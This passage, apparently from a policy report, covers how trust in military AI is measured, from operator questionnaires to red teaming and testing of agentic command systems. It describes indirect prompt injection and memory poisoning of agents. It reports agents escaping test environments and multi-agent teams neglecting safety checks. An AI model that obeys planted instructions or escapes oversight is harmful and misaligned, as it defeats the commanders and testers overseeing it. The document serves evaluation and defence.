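The values are much harder to interpret. For a network that classified breast tumours, trust was 0.62 with one threshold for a "large" correction and 0.88 with another. The threshold doesn't affect the network's answers, which were 97% accurate in both cases. For another network, trained on damaged data, trust was 0.28 when the researchers described the data as completely uncertain, but 0.11 when they described it as half uncertain, a quarter trusted and a quarter distrusted. Ouattara and colleagues say this difference comes partly from their rules for combining values.

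They recommend first measuring trust in a healthy network of the same design, then watching for drops. In one test, trust fell by about 32% whether they corrupted a tenth of the training labels or half of them. The drop therefore indicated a problem but not its severity, unless they gave the method the error rate in advance.

Ouattara and colleagues also leave evasion out of their threat model. A high trust value might mean that nobody tampered with the drone's training pictures, but it would not show whether a printed pattern could hide a tank from the drone. Some newer work avoids giving a whole model one fixed value. *CUBICS* (2026), for example, uses subjective logic to estimate how a learned component performs in particular situations.

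### The trouble with averages

Even with a good score for each characteristic, someone who wants one number still has to combine them. Suppose two systems have the following results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | System A | System B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.9 | 0.65 | A |
| Explainability | 0.9 | 0.65 | A |
| Security | 0.3 | 0.65 | B |
| **Mean** | 0.70 | 0.65 | A |
| **Geometric mean** (cube root of the product) | 0.62 | 0.65 | B |
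| **Minimum** | 0.3 | 0.65 | B |

The mean allows A's clear explanations to make up for its poor security. But an enemy will look for the weakest part he can reach, and if he can defeat A through its security, its reliability when it isn't under attack will not help the unit that depends on it. This is a good argument for using the minimum, and it agrees with NIST's view that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. One step of Ouattara and colleagues' method similarly takes the lowest belief and the highest disbelief.

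The minimum has drawbacks too. If B's developers raised its reliability from 0.65 to 0.95, its minimum would stay at 0.65, even though every unit using it would notice the improvement. The lowest score may also be for a property that hardly matters to the task. For example, a system that sorts spare parts in a guarded warehouse may not need to give many explanations, and an enemy can't directly attack a lack of them.

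The usual way to adjust a mean is to weight its components. If reliability and explainability have equal weights, A scores higher than B only if security has less than about 42% of the total weight. Someone who sets security's weight at 40% has therefore chosen A, perhaps without realising it.

A score's published weights can also differ from its effective weights. *CRiDiT* (2026) scores people's trust in a system by combining their behaviour, weighted 0.7, with their own ratings, weighted 0.3. However, the formula squares these weights and rescales them to add up to 1, so the effective weights are 0.845 and 0.155. People's own ratings therefore have about half the influence that the published weights suggest.

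No combining rule can make scores comparable if they were measured differently for each system. A's 0.3 for security might come from a red team whose attacks succeeded 70% of the time. Against a weaker team that succeeded 10% of the time, A would get 0.9 for security and score higher than B under all three rules. The choice of threat model can therefore matter more than the choice between a mean and a minimum.

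### One score or a profile

Supporters of a single score can point out that officials must compare dozens of systems and will not read dozens of long reports. A low number on the first page may get a commander's attention when a warning on page 60 would not. A fixed procedure also makes different teams consider the same questions. Pomales and Charnetzki expect their procedure to be repeatable and to help testers who are new to AI.

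A stronger argument for a single score is that somebody has to combine the evidence anyway, because the decision to field a system is usually yes or no. An official who combines it in her head may give security a weight of 10% without knowing it. With a formula, others can at least see the weight and object to it.

Critics reply that a formula can hide judgments as easily as reveal them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate quantitative measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. In the examples above, someone could manipulate the score by adding weak attacks, changing a threshold or choosing a weight of 40%.

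Tate objects to treating trust as a single thing, because different decisions need different evidence. Letting a vehicle drive on a test range, for instance, requires a different argument from certifying it for use in the field. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), an article for military testers, adds that trustworthiness depends on the user's goals, the surroundings and the level of risk, and changes over time. System A could be the better choice for the guarded warehouse and the worse one for the front line, so a single ranking would be wrong for one of those settings.

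The main alternative to a single score is a profile, which reports each characteristic separately. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile with levels for each characteristic. A robot vacuum cleaner might reach level 1 for covering more than 80% of the floor and level 4 for covering more than 98%. For security, the researchers suggest using penetration tests and red teaming to measure results such as the number of vulnerabilities and the attack success rate. They have not yet validated the model in practice.

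Officials can still get a yes or a no from a profile by setting a minimum level for each characteristic in each use. The drone might need level 2 for security to search open country and level 4 to declare a road clear. As with the minimum rule, a strength can't make up for a dangerous weakness, but the characteristics don't all have to reach the same level. People would still argue about the levels, but how much security a task needs is easier to discuss than whether security deserves 40% or 45% of a total.

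A profile can still leave out something important. After reviewing 128 works, Máté and colleagues found no agreed list of characteristics for autonomous systems, so each organisation has to choose its own. In their example, the profile for users of the vacuum cleaner leaves out safety, security and accountability because these may not directly affect users' trust in it, though certification agencies would still need all three. If a force based a drone's profile only on what its operators cared about, the red team's results might not appear in it. A test office could prevent this by requiring the same characteristics for every programme and printing "not tested" wherever a result is missing.

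## Measuring operators' trust in AI-enabled weapons

Even a complete profile of a system doesn't determine how operators will use it. They may follow a poor target recogniser because it is usually right about easy targets, or switch off a good one after one embarrassing mistake. A force needs to know both how far its operators rely on the system and how far they should, and the Pentagon has funded research on how to find out.

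### The centre and its guidebook

In 2023, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). No established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI existed at the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. The Pentagon set aside about $20 million. Its director for trusted AI, Kimberly Sablon, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI* that researchers would start with tabletop exercises and use what they learned to design simulations.

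In April 2025, Andrew Mellinger and three colleagues published the centre's guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that contain machine-learning models. It covers both "system trustworthiness and operator trust", according to the research notes *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). The centre defines calibrated trust as a process of working towards an ideal match between people's trust and the machine's strengths and weaknesses, according to a second set of notes, *CaTE Guidebook provides recommendations on discussing, designing, and integrating trust* (2026).

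Testers therefore have to measure both sides of that match, but the definition doesn't include a unit for either, and the guidebook draws on "emerging" metrics and tools rather than a settled standard. The centre's other work is also split between the two sides. *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) advises developers on preparing data, which affects the system, while the US Army's Armaments Center studied the soldiers.

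### Six events with 114 soldiers

*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng et al., 2025) describes how the Army team collected its data. Most participants were infantry soldiers.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks, first without robots and then with those the Army might have in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled drones, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
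| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Trained and fought mock battles by day and night; 11 of them used an armed drone |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18 soldiers) or trained with an armed robot (6) |

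The researchers used questionnaires and group discussions, and fixed cameras and microphones to soldiers during the exercises. Existing questionnaires came mostly from civilians or from young service members with little field experience, so the team wrote its own with advice from West Point. Soldiers used it to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out an order to kill without supervision.

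The published results are mainly about the questionnaire. Mezzacappa and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together, and found four groups. Three were easy to interpret: whether the device follows the plan and works, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but the answers counted against the overall measure. The team concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or combined two questions in one.

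The more important question in Mezzacappa and colleagues' study is whether soldiers' trust follows the weapons' performance. At the live-fire event, the researchers divided drone users into three groups whose drones succeeded to different degrees, which is a good way to test this. The event ended when all three drones had broken. In the virtual environment, the researchers also measured how much soldiers relied on the weapons. They were still analysing their data and reported no trust or reliance scores from either event, so the study does not yet show whether soldiers trusted these weapons too much or too little.

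### The Trust of Automated Systems Test

The Institute for Defense Analyses developed a shorter questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Users rate their agreement with nine statements. Four cover whether they understand what the system should do, what it can do, what its limits are and how it carries out tasks. The other five cover performance, including whether the system works consistently, whether it helps users reach their goals and whether they feel comfortable relying on its information.

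In 2020, Wojton, Porter and colleagues tested TOAST on a group of people with military ties and a group of civilians. In both groups, the answers separated into understanding and performance, as intended, and people's TOAST scores predicted their scores on related psychological measures. This is decent evidence that the scale measures an attitude, but weaker evidence of what people will do with a real system.

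Porter and Fealing (2022), in an April presentation titled *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, recommended TOAST for any person using any system, including to predict when operators would misuse or neglect a system. Their July report, which has the same main title, described an experiment that did not support using TOAST to predict misuse or neglect.

In one experiment, 294 people recruited online sorted pictures of full cartridges, which soldiers needed, from pictures of empty casings, which had to go back to a warehouse. Participants could let a program called Helper do the sorting. It was right 90% of the time for some participants and 60% for others. They first decided picture by picture whether to use it, and then for four pictures at a time, with different penalties for mistakes. Their choices settled down after about 15 pictures. But how much they ended up relying on Helper did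 not correlate with their scores on TOAST, a trust questionnaire, at the end of the experiment.

The scores also fell significantly during the second phase for both the good and bad versions of Helper, although neither version's accuracy had changed. A drop in a unit's TOAST score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its equipment has got worse.

One experiment with people paid a dollar or two to sort pictures doesn't prove that TOAST would fail with soldiers, but anyone who wants to use the score as a forecast now has to show that it works as one. TOAST also relies on operators to rate their own understanding, a limitation that no validation study can remove. An operator can strongly agree that she knows the drone's limits and be wrong about them. To check, testers would have to ask her what the drone will do in fog, for example, and compare her answer with a test flight in those conditions.

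Other questionnaires have similar problems. *Developing AI Trust* counts more than 60 of them, and Razin and Feigh (2023) found that the quality of their validation varied greatly. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) concludes from two studies that one of the most popular, which has 12 items, is valid and reliable for AI. But Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues had earlier investigated whether that survey biases people's answers, and their paper, *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, notes that trust may not perfectly predict reliance. For military aviation, Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024) had scientists and pilots rate 57 measures of trust, including behavioural and physiological ones. Their paper, *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings*, recommends 28 but calls for further research on how well these work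 in operations.

### What operators accept and reject

Operators' behaviour is a better guide than their stated trust because their behaviour affects the outcome. If an operator writes that she distrusts a target-recognition system but approves every target it suggests, her scepticism does not protect anyone from its mistakes.

Suppose an AI-enabled weapon makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Operator A accepts 78 of the right ones and 17 of the 20 wrong ones. Her rate of wrongful rejection, a measure of under-reliance, is 2 in 80, or 2.5%, and her rate of wrongful acceptance, a measure of over-reliance, is 17 in 20, or 85%. Her over-reliance is easy to miss in her overall acceptance rate, because accepting 95 of 100 recommendations from a mostly accurate system sounds reasonable. The table compares her with two other operators and counts a decision as right if the operator accepts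 a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 78 | 64 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 17 | 16 | 4 |
| Times the operator agreed | 95 | 80 | 74 |
| Wrongful rejection | 2.5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Wrongful acceptance | 85% | 80% | 20% |
| Right decisions | 81 | 68 | 86 |

The system alone would have been right 80 times, so A's supervision improved the result by one decision. B accepted right and wrong recommendations equally often, and the unit would have done better without her. Comparing average trust with average accuracy can't reveal this, because she agreed 80% of the time with a system that is right 80% of the time and so looks perfectly calibrated. Testers need to know which recommendations were right, and to count wrong recommendations accepted separately from right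 ones rejected.

C made the most correct decisions, but she may not be the best operator for every weapon. If the recommendations are to fire at vehicles that might be friendly, A's 17 wrongful acceptances are very serious. If they are to intercept incoming missiles, C's ten wrongful rejections may be worse than A's two.

Behaviour is an imperfect measure of trust. Porter and Fealing point out that people may rely on a system because they are bored or overworked, even if they don't trust it much. An operator with 40 video feeds might accept every recommendation because she is overworked, and training her to be more suspicious wouldn't help. Asking her is the quickest way to find out, so *Developing AI Trust* sensibly recommends combining surveys with other measures. A survey may explain why she accepted a wrong recommendation, but testers have to observe the mistake first.

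The testers also need to observe enough wrong recommendations. With only 20, A's true rate of wrongful acceptance could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. If the system were right 99% of the time, the testers would have to watch about 2,000 recommendations to see 20 wrong ones.

### Attacks and disclosed flaws

A red team can supply the missing errors. Suppose penetration testers replace the hypothetical drone's model file, cutting its share of correct labels from 80% to 40%. The system immediately becomes less trustworthy, but the operator's trust won't fall until she notices. Testers can record how many wrong labels she accepts before then and how long she takes to report a problem, much as cyber testers already record how long defenders take to detect an intruder.

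The test needs a control group of crews using an unaltered drone. If eight of ten crews with the altered model report that something is wrong, but so do seven of ten with the normal model, the result is little evidence that crews can detect the alteration. Even with a control group, the test may underestimate how often crews wrongly accept the model's output, because crews who know that a red team is involved will probably watch the screen more closely than they would months into a deployment.

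The red team's report then creates a second problem, because someone has to tell the operators about the flaw. Suppose they learn that a printed pattern hides vehicles from the drone's model. The drone's reports of "no vehicle" now deserve less trust wherever an enemy has had time to print patterns. Its reports of a vehicle deserve as much as before. A tester could run the same kinds of scene before and after the briefing:

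| | Accepted before | Accepted after | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reports of a vehicle | 95% | 60% | Fell too far |
| False reports of no vehicle | 90% | 85% | Did not fall enough |

These hypothetical operators have become more suspicious of the wrong reports. A questionnaire would probably show that their trust fell after bad news, which is the result a tester would hope for.

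Research outside combat suggests that operators could trust a system too little or too much. *Developing AI Trust* describes "contagion", in which a failure in one function lowers people's trust in others, whether or not the functions are connected. It also cites an experiment in which people followed robots out of a building in a simulated emergency, although they had seen the robots make mistakes that would have killed or seriously injured someone.

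Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, measured drivers' trust repeatedly during simulated drives in an automated car. Malfunctions lowered trust temporarily, and it recovered as the car drove on without errors. Telling drivers about the system's limits before the first drive prevented the drop. That is encouraging for a force that plans to brief its operators, but steadier trust is better only if the system is still trustworthy, and an error-free hour after an attack doesn't show that it is.

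The military studies have not yet settled either point. Ten Army soldiers heard why drones had failed and then filled in trust questionnaires, but Mezzacappa and colleagues did not publish the scores. The reported conditions of the six events included no cyberattack or adversarial pattern. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering* (Saliba, 2025) describes a Pentagon-funded contest to design an AI-enabled system that guides troops through a minefield, and lists assessing how trust degrades and recovers after a disturbance as future work.

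Research on operators' trust could be combined with red teaming fairly easily. *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy* (Sablon, 2025), a set of slides on the Pentagon's plans, lists the trust centre and a team for continuous red teaming as separate efforts. A red team that already has permission to attack a drone could leave the operators at their screens while trust researchers record what the operators accept from the system.

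### Whether more trust is better

High trust is not good in itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. According to *Developing AI Trust*, the crews had time to work out that the targets were not missiles, but their training had taught them to trust the system rather than question it. Vendors benefit from raising trust as far as they can, so a test office that reported a rise in trust as a success, without checking whether the system had improved, would be helping vendors sell it.

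But an unused system protects nobody. In the same war, the Patriot intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. If crews had never let it fire, they would have spared both aircraft but intercepted none of the missiles. Saliba likewise lists under-use as harmful to the mission, along with the misplaced confidence that comes with over-reliance.

Both arguments are right, so a rule against excessive trust isn't enough. MITRE's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017) concludes that trust in a system should not exceed its trustworthiness, but a force could follow that rule by never using its drones.

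MITRE's practical suggestion is better. It compares autonomous systems with twin-engine airliners, which regulators allow to fly further from the nearest diversion airport as confidence in their engines grows. A force could similarly use the drone to search open country first and give it harder tasks as it proves reliable. The comparison is weaker in war because the drone, unlike an airliner's engines, faces an enemy trying to make it fail.

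## AI agents in military command

A force can give a drone harder tasks as it proves reliable, provided that the drone has not changed. It is difficult to guarantee this for an AI agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it search data, use tools, keep notes and work through a task in many steps. An agent may behave differently in its third week because of notes it wrote in its first, even if nobody has changed its software. Armed forces have begun to use agents in headquarters to gather intelligence and propose options to commanders.

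### Maven and Agent Network

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, brought language models into targeting on a large scale. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts data from satellites, drones and other sources on one map and ranks the aircraft or weapons available for a strike. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

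Maven's language model at the time was Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of its role differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as a sophisticated interface to Maven's other parts and says it did not recommend targets directly. CSIS partly supports Defense One's account, since image-recognition models find many of the possible targets. But a former Maven official says language models can also pick out patterns in thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. A target list could therefore depend on a language model's work even if the model did not recommend any of the targets itself.

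In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project that gives agents a larger role. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". They do not select or strike targets on their own. The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but does not describe the tests. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department later missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network.

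Agents are also spreading through other Pentagon offices. An intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026).

### Claims, evidence and argument

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether forces can keep promises like the one about Agent Network. It divides an assurance case into three parts: claims about the system, evidence from tests, and the argument that connects them.

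For the drone that recognises vehicles, the claim might be that it finds at least 70% of armoured vehicles in open country by day. The evidence is that it found 80 out of 100 on a test range. The argument is that the drone in the field uses the same model, the country looks like the range, and the enemy's vehicles look like the ones in the test. If the enemy starts putting printed patterns on its vehicles, the test result is still true, but it no longer supports the claim because the vehicles no longer look like the ones in the test.

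Richard and colleagues collected 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British or from NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They sorted the eight assumptions they found into four groups: specifiability, stability, composability and supervisability. They conclude that agents weaken all eight. They inferred this from how agents work and did not test any military agents. They also accept that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

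### Eight assumptions

Specifiability means that testers can describe the system well enough in advance to choose tests for it. They can't test every case, so they sort cases into kinds and test a few of each, assuming that cases of the same kind will turn out alike. An agent that reassigns units during a battle might propose moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, or taking away the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester could treat them as the same kind, test only the harmless one, and approve the agent for both.

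Testers also assume that they know the inputs in advance. An agent that maintains a naval group's map of nearby ships and submarines chooses which radars, aircraft and allied reports to consult. If the map gets worse when testers add fog, the cause could be the fog or the agent's choice of different sources. An enemy can exploit this freedom through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the agent is likely to retrieve. A false report in an allied database might include an order to ignore a certain submarine, and the agent might obey it.

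A third assumption is that the list of connected systems stays fixed. In a coalition, an ally's agent may join the network after the tests, with its own rules of engagement and chain of authority. The certified list is then out of date, and it is no longer clear which country is responsible for what.

Stability means that the system stays the same from one trial to the next and from the test to the field. Testers who repeat a trial assume that they are sampling one steady process. Two staffs that give a planning agent the same problem may get different plans without either making a mistake, so one good plan is weak evidence that the next will be good.

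They also assume that evidence stays current until somebody changes the system. The naval agent passes its map from one watch to the next, along with its own inferences, which the relieving officer can't distinguish from observations. Those inferences affect what the agent does next, but they didn't exist when testers examined it. No one has installed new software, so no rule requires a new test. The navy could freeze the agent's memory, but would lose the continuity it wanted.

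The last assumption about stability is that the goal stays fixed. An agent that coordinates several levels of command may change its priorities, for example by moving a bridge from third to first. It may do this because it has good new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the new list looks the same in both cases.

Composability means that parts which work separately will also work together. A planning agent might assign supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three subagents. Each returns a sound plan, but the supply plan is based on an attack on Thursday and the strike plan on an attack on Tuesday. Testing each subagent alone would not reveal the conflict. Staff officers used to catch such conflicts when they talked to one another, but the agent has replaced some of those conversations.

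Supervisability means that a person can notice a bad decision and stop it in time. The agent that reassigns units sets the pace of the work, so the officer who approves its proposals has the least time for each one when the battle is most intense. If she approves 99% of them, the agent may be excellent, or she may have stopped reading them. Researchers have found this kind of over-reliance in operators of simpler systems. Richard and colleagues recommend recording which proposals officers reject and why, but they leave methods for testing supervision to later research.

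The testers in all these examples could have followed their procedures perfectly and reported true results, but they lack a good reason to expect the agent to behave in the field as it did in the test.

Human staffs have most of the same faults. Officers given the same problem also produce different plans, carry old assumptions from one week to the next and misread their commanders. Forces rely on them anyway, but they have long experience of how officers fail, and two headquarters rarely make the same mistake at the same time, whereas copies of one model easily could. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest buying from several suppliers.

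### Errors over many steps

An agent's task may take dozens of steps, such as choosing a database, writing a query, reading the answer and deciding what to look up next. If the agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, it gets 50 in a row right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. An agent that looks nearly perfect in a test of single steps would therefore fail about two in five 50-step tasks.

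| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

To complete 50 steps correctly 95% of the time, the agent needs a success rate of about 99.9% per step. Confirming that rate for a single kind of step would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Real steps are seldom independent, because each one starts from the result of the last, and this can raise or lower the agent's success rate. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to 78%. If its mistakes all occur in a tenth of its tasks, where it gets 10% of the steps wrong, it still averages 99% per step but completes 90% of tasks. But an agent that gets 99% of steps right in a short test may do worse as a long task fills its memory. If its rate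 fell to 97% for the last 25 steps, it would complete only 36% of tasks.

Agents with the same score on single-step tests can perform very differently in a headquarters, so testers have to run whole tasks many times. They also have to examine the steps as well as the final answer. An agent might send a classified query to the wrong network and still produce a sensible plan, and a tester who read only the plan would miss the breach.

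### How long a red-team result lasts

The success rate of attacks on an agent depends on the threat model, the language model the agent uses, the tools it can reach and the contents of its memory. Suppose a red team plants false messages to make the reassigning agent move a unit, and 2 of 40 attempts succeed. A month later, technicians connect the agent to an ally's logistics system, where anyone with a contractor's password can post a message. The 5% success rate applies only to the agent as it was before that connection.

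Memory also makes it hard to tell whether an attack has failed. An enemy could plant a false report that the agent stores but doesn't use until it plans a river crossing three weeks later. A red team with one week on site would record that attempt as a failure. Testers can look for delayed effects by putting false entries directly into the agent's memory and watching what it plans, but they can try only a few of the memories it might build up in service.

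Successful attacks stay useful for longer than failed ones. A force can keep the two messages that worked and retry them on every new version with little effort. If they still work, the weakness is still there, but if they fail, it may remain, because a slightly different message might work. The 38 failures were weaker evidence to begin with, and they lose most of their value when the configuration changes.

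Maven has already switched AI models. The Pentagon began to remove Claude after Anthropic refused to drop limits on using it for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He added that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok far faster. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief said the replacement had no operational impact.

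These are good signs about daily use, but they don't show how the new models behave under attack. According to Scientific American, every model fails in its own characteristic ways, so red-team results obtained with Claude can't be assumed to apply to the new models. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports more than 100,000 users, so the change affects many people.

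Michael wants several models because a force that depends on one is stuck if its developer falls behind. But using several multiplies the testing. Three models with four sets of tools, for example, make 12 configurations to attack. Kane and Chaudhry note that in May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in the staff and facilities to evaluate the models.

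### From one agent to a team

Good results for a single agent may not hold for a team of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model, for each of five versions of Claude. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

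No program could meet both goals. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much safety to give up.

Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for two others, and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A tester therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from a single agent's, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

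Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. One agent had divided the work among the other eight, and most of them kept to their own parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to try to fix any harm they found. In the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the evidence from the news task was weaker.

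Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any agent's work. This brought most teams back to about the level of a single agent.

The study covers only Claude models and civilian tasks, so its percentages don't apply to a military headquarters. But a team of planning agents would face a similar conflict between speed and checking, and it would also have an enemy. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. A red team should therefore attack the whole team of agents, and again whenever an agent joins or leaves.

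### Narrower claims with an expiry date

Richard and colleagues think public test methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for use in command". They propose ten narrower claims that an assurance case might support as methods mature. The table summarises four of them.

| Narrower claim | How testers could support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for a stated role in stated conditions | Draw test scenarios from those conditions, as developers of self-driving cars do | An enemy will try to create other conditions |
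| Testers can recognise a bad step even if the final answer looks right | Record every use of a tool and check the choice, order and effect | Automated judges can change their verdict when an agent's written reasoning changes but its actions do not |
| The agent can't take certain actions without permission | Run separate software that checks each action against written rules and blocks violations | Permitted actions may still be foolish |
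| Results vary within a known range | Repeat the same task with the same model, tools and starting memory | The range may change as the memory grows |

The claim about blocked actions is probably the most useful against an enemy, because it doesn't depend on the language model behaving well. If the checking software blocks every order to move a unit unless an officer has signed it, a planted message may fool the agent completely, but the unit won't move without a signature. Red teams can attack the checking software with methods they already know. However, nobody can write "follow the commander's intent" as a rule of this kind, and the officer may sign a bad order.

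Richard and colleagues also propose that evidence should expire, and that a named person or office should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the reassigning agent, a red-team result might lapse after 60 days, or sooner if anyone changes the model, adds a tool or connects another agent, or if the agent's behaviour moves outside the range that testers measured. In a related arrangement, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for limited changes to a medical device in advance, so that the maker doesn't need a new approval for each one.

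Expiry dates would make it harder for an official to rely on a report about last year's agent. They would also be expensive, especially with the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models. If a full red-team exercise takes six weeks, each result could expire before the next one is ready, and officials would be tempted to extend the dates. Nobody yet knows how large a change in behaviour should cancel a result, and Richard and colleagues list this as a main unsolved problem.

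### Learning from agents in service

Some of the missing evidence can come only from use, because no test range can reproduce six months of an agent's accumulated memory or the habits of the officers who work with it. Testing has also become risky. AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026, in one case by the hundreds, according to *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (Croxton, 2026). Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding as a decision that officials have to keep making.

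In staged fielding, a headquarters might first run the agent alongside its staff for three months without acting on the agent's proposals, then use it for supply runs, and only later for strikes. Meanwhile, engineers could keep an unchanged copy of the certified agent, give both versions the same sample of live inputs, and investigate when their answers differ. The fixed copy is important because a monitor that compares this week's behaviour only with last week's may never detect a slow drift.

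Even a good monitor of this kind detects only changes, so it would miss a fault that both copies had from the start. Early fielding also may not resemble the war that follows. An agent that did well with ten proposals a day in peacetime would be untested at the pace of the first day in Iran.

The greatest drawback is that a force finds some of the faults by acting on wrong recommendations. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. If every strike had depended on an agent's recommendation, one recommendation in 200 had been wrong, and reviewers had needed a week to discover the fault, US forces would have carried out about 12 wrong strikes by then.

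Such evidence can arrive late, as in the bombing of the school in Minab, where a review of the strike could correct the outdated record only after the children were dead. According to Defense One's account of the preliminary investigation, the building had once belonged to the military base next door, and US intelligence apparently missed that it had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Defense One concludes that Maven let targeting move faster than people could check it. That is plausible but unproven, because a slower staff using the same record might have made the same mistake.
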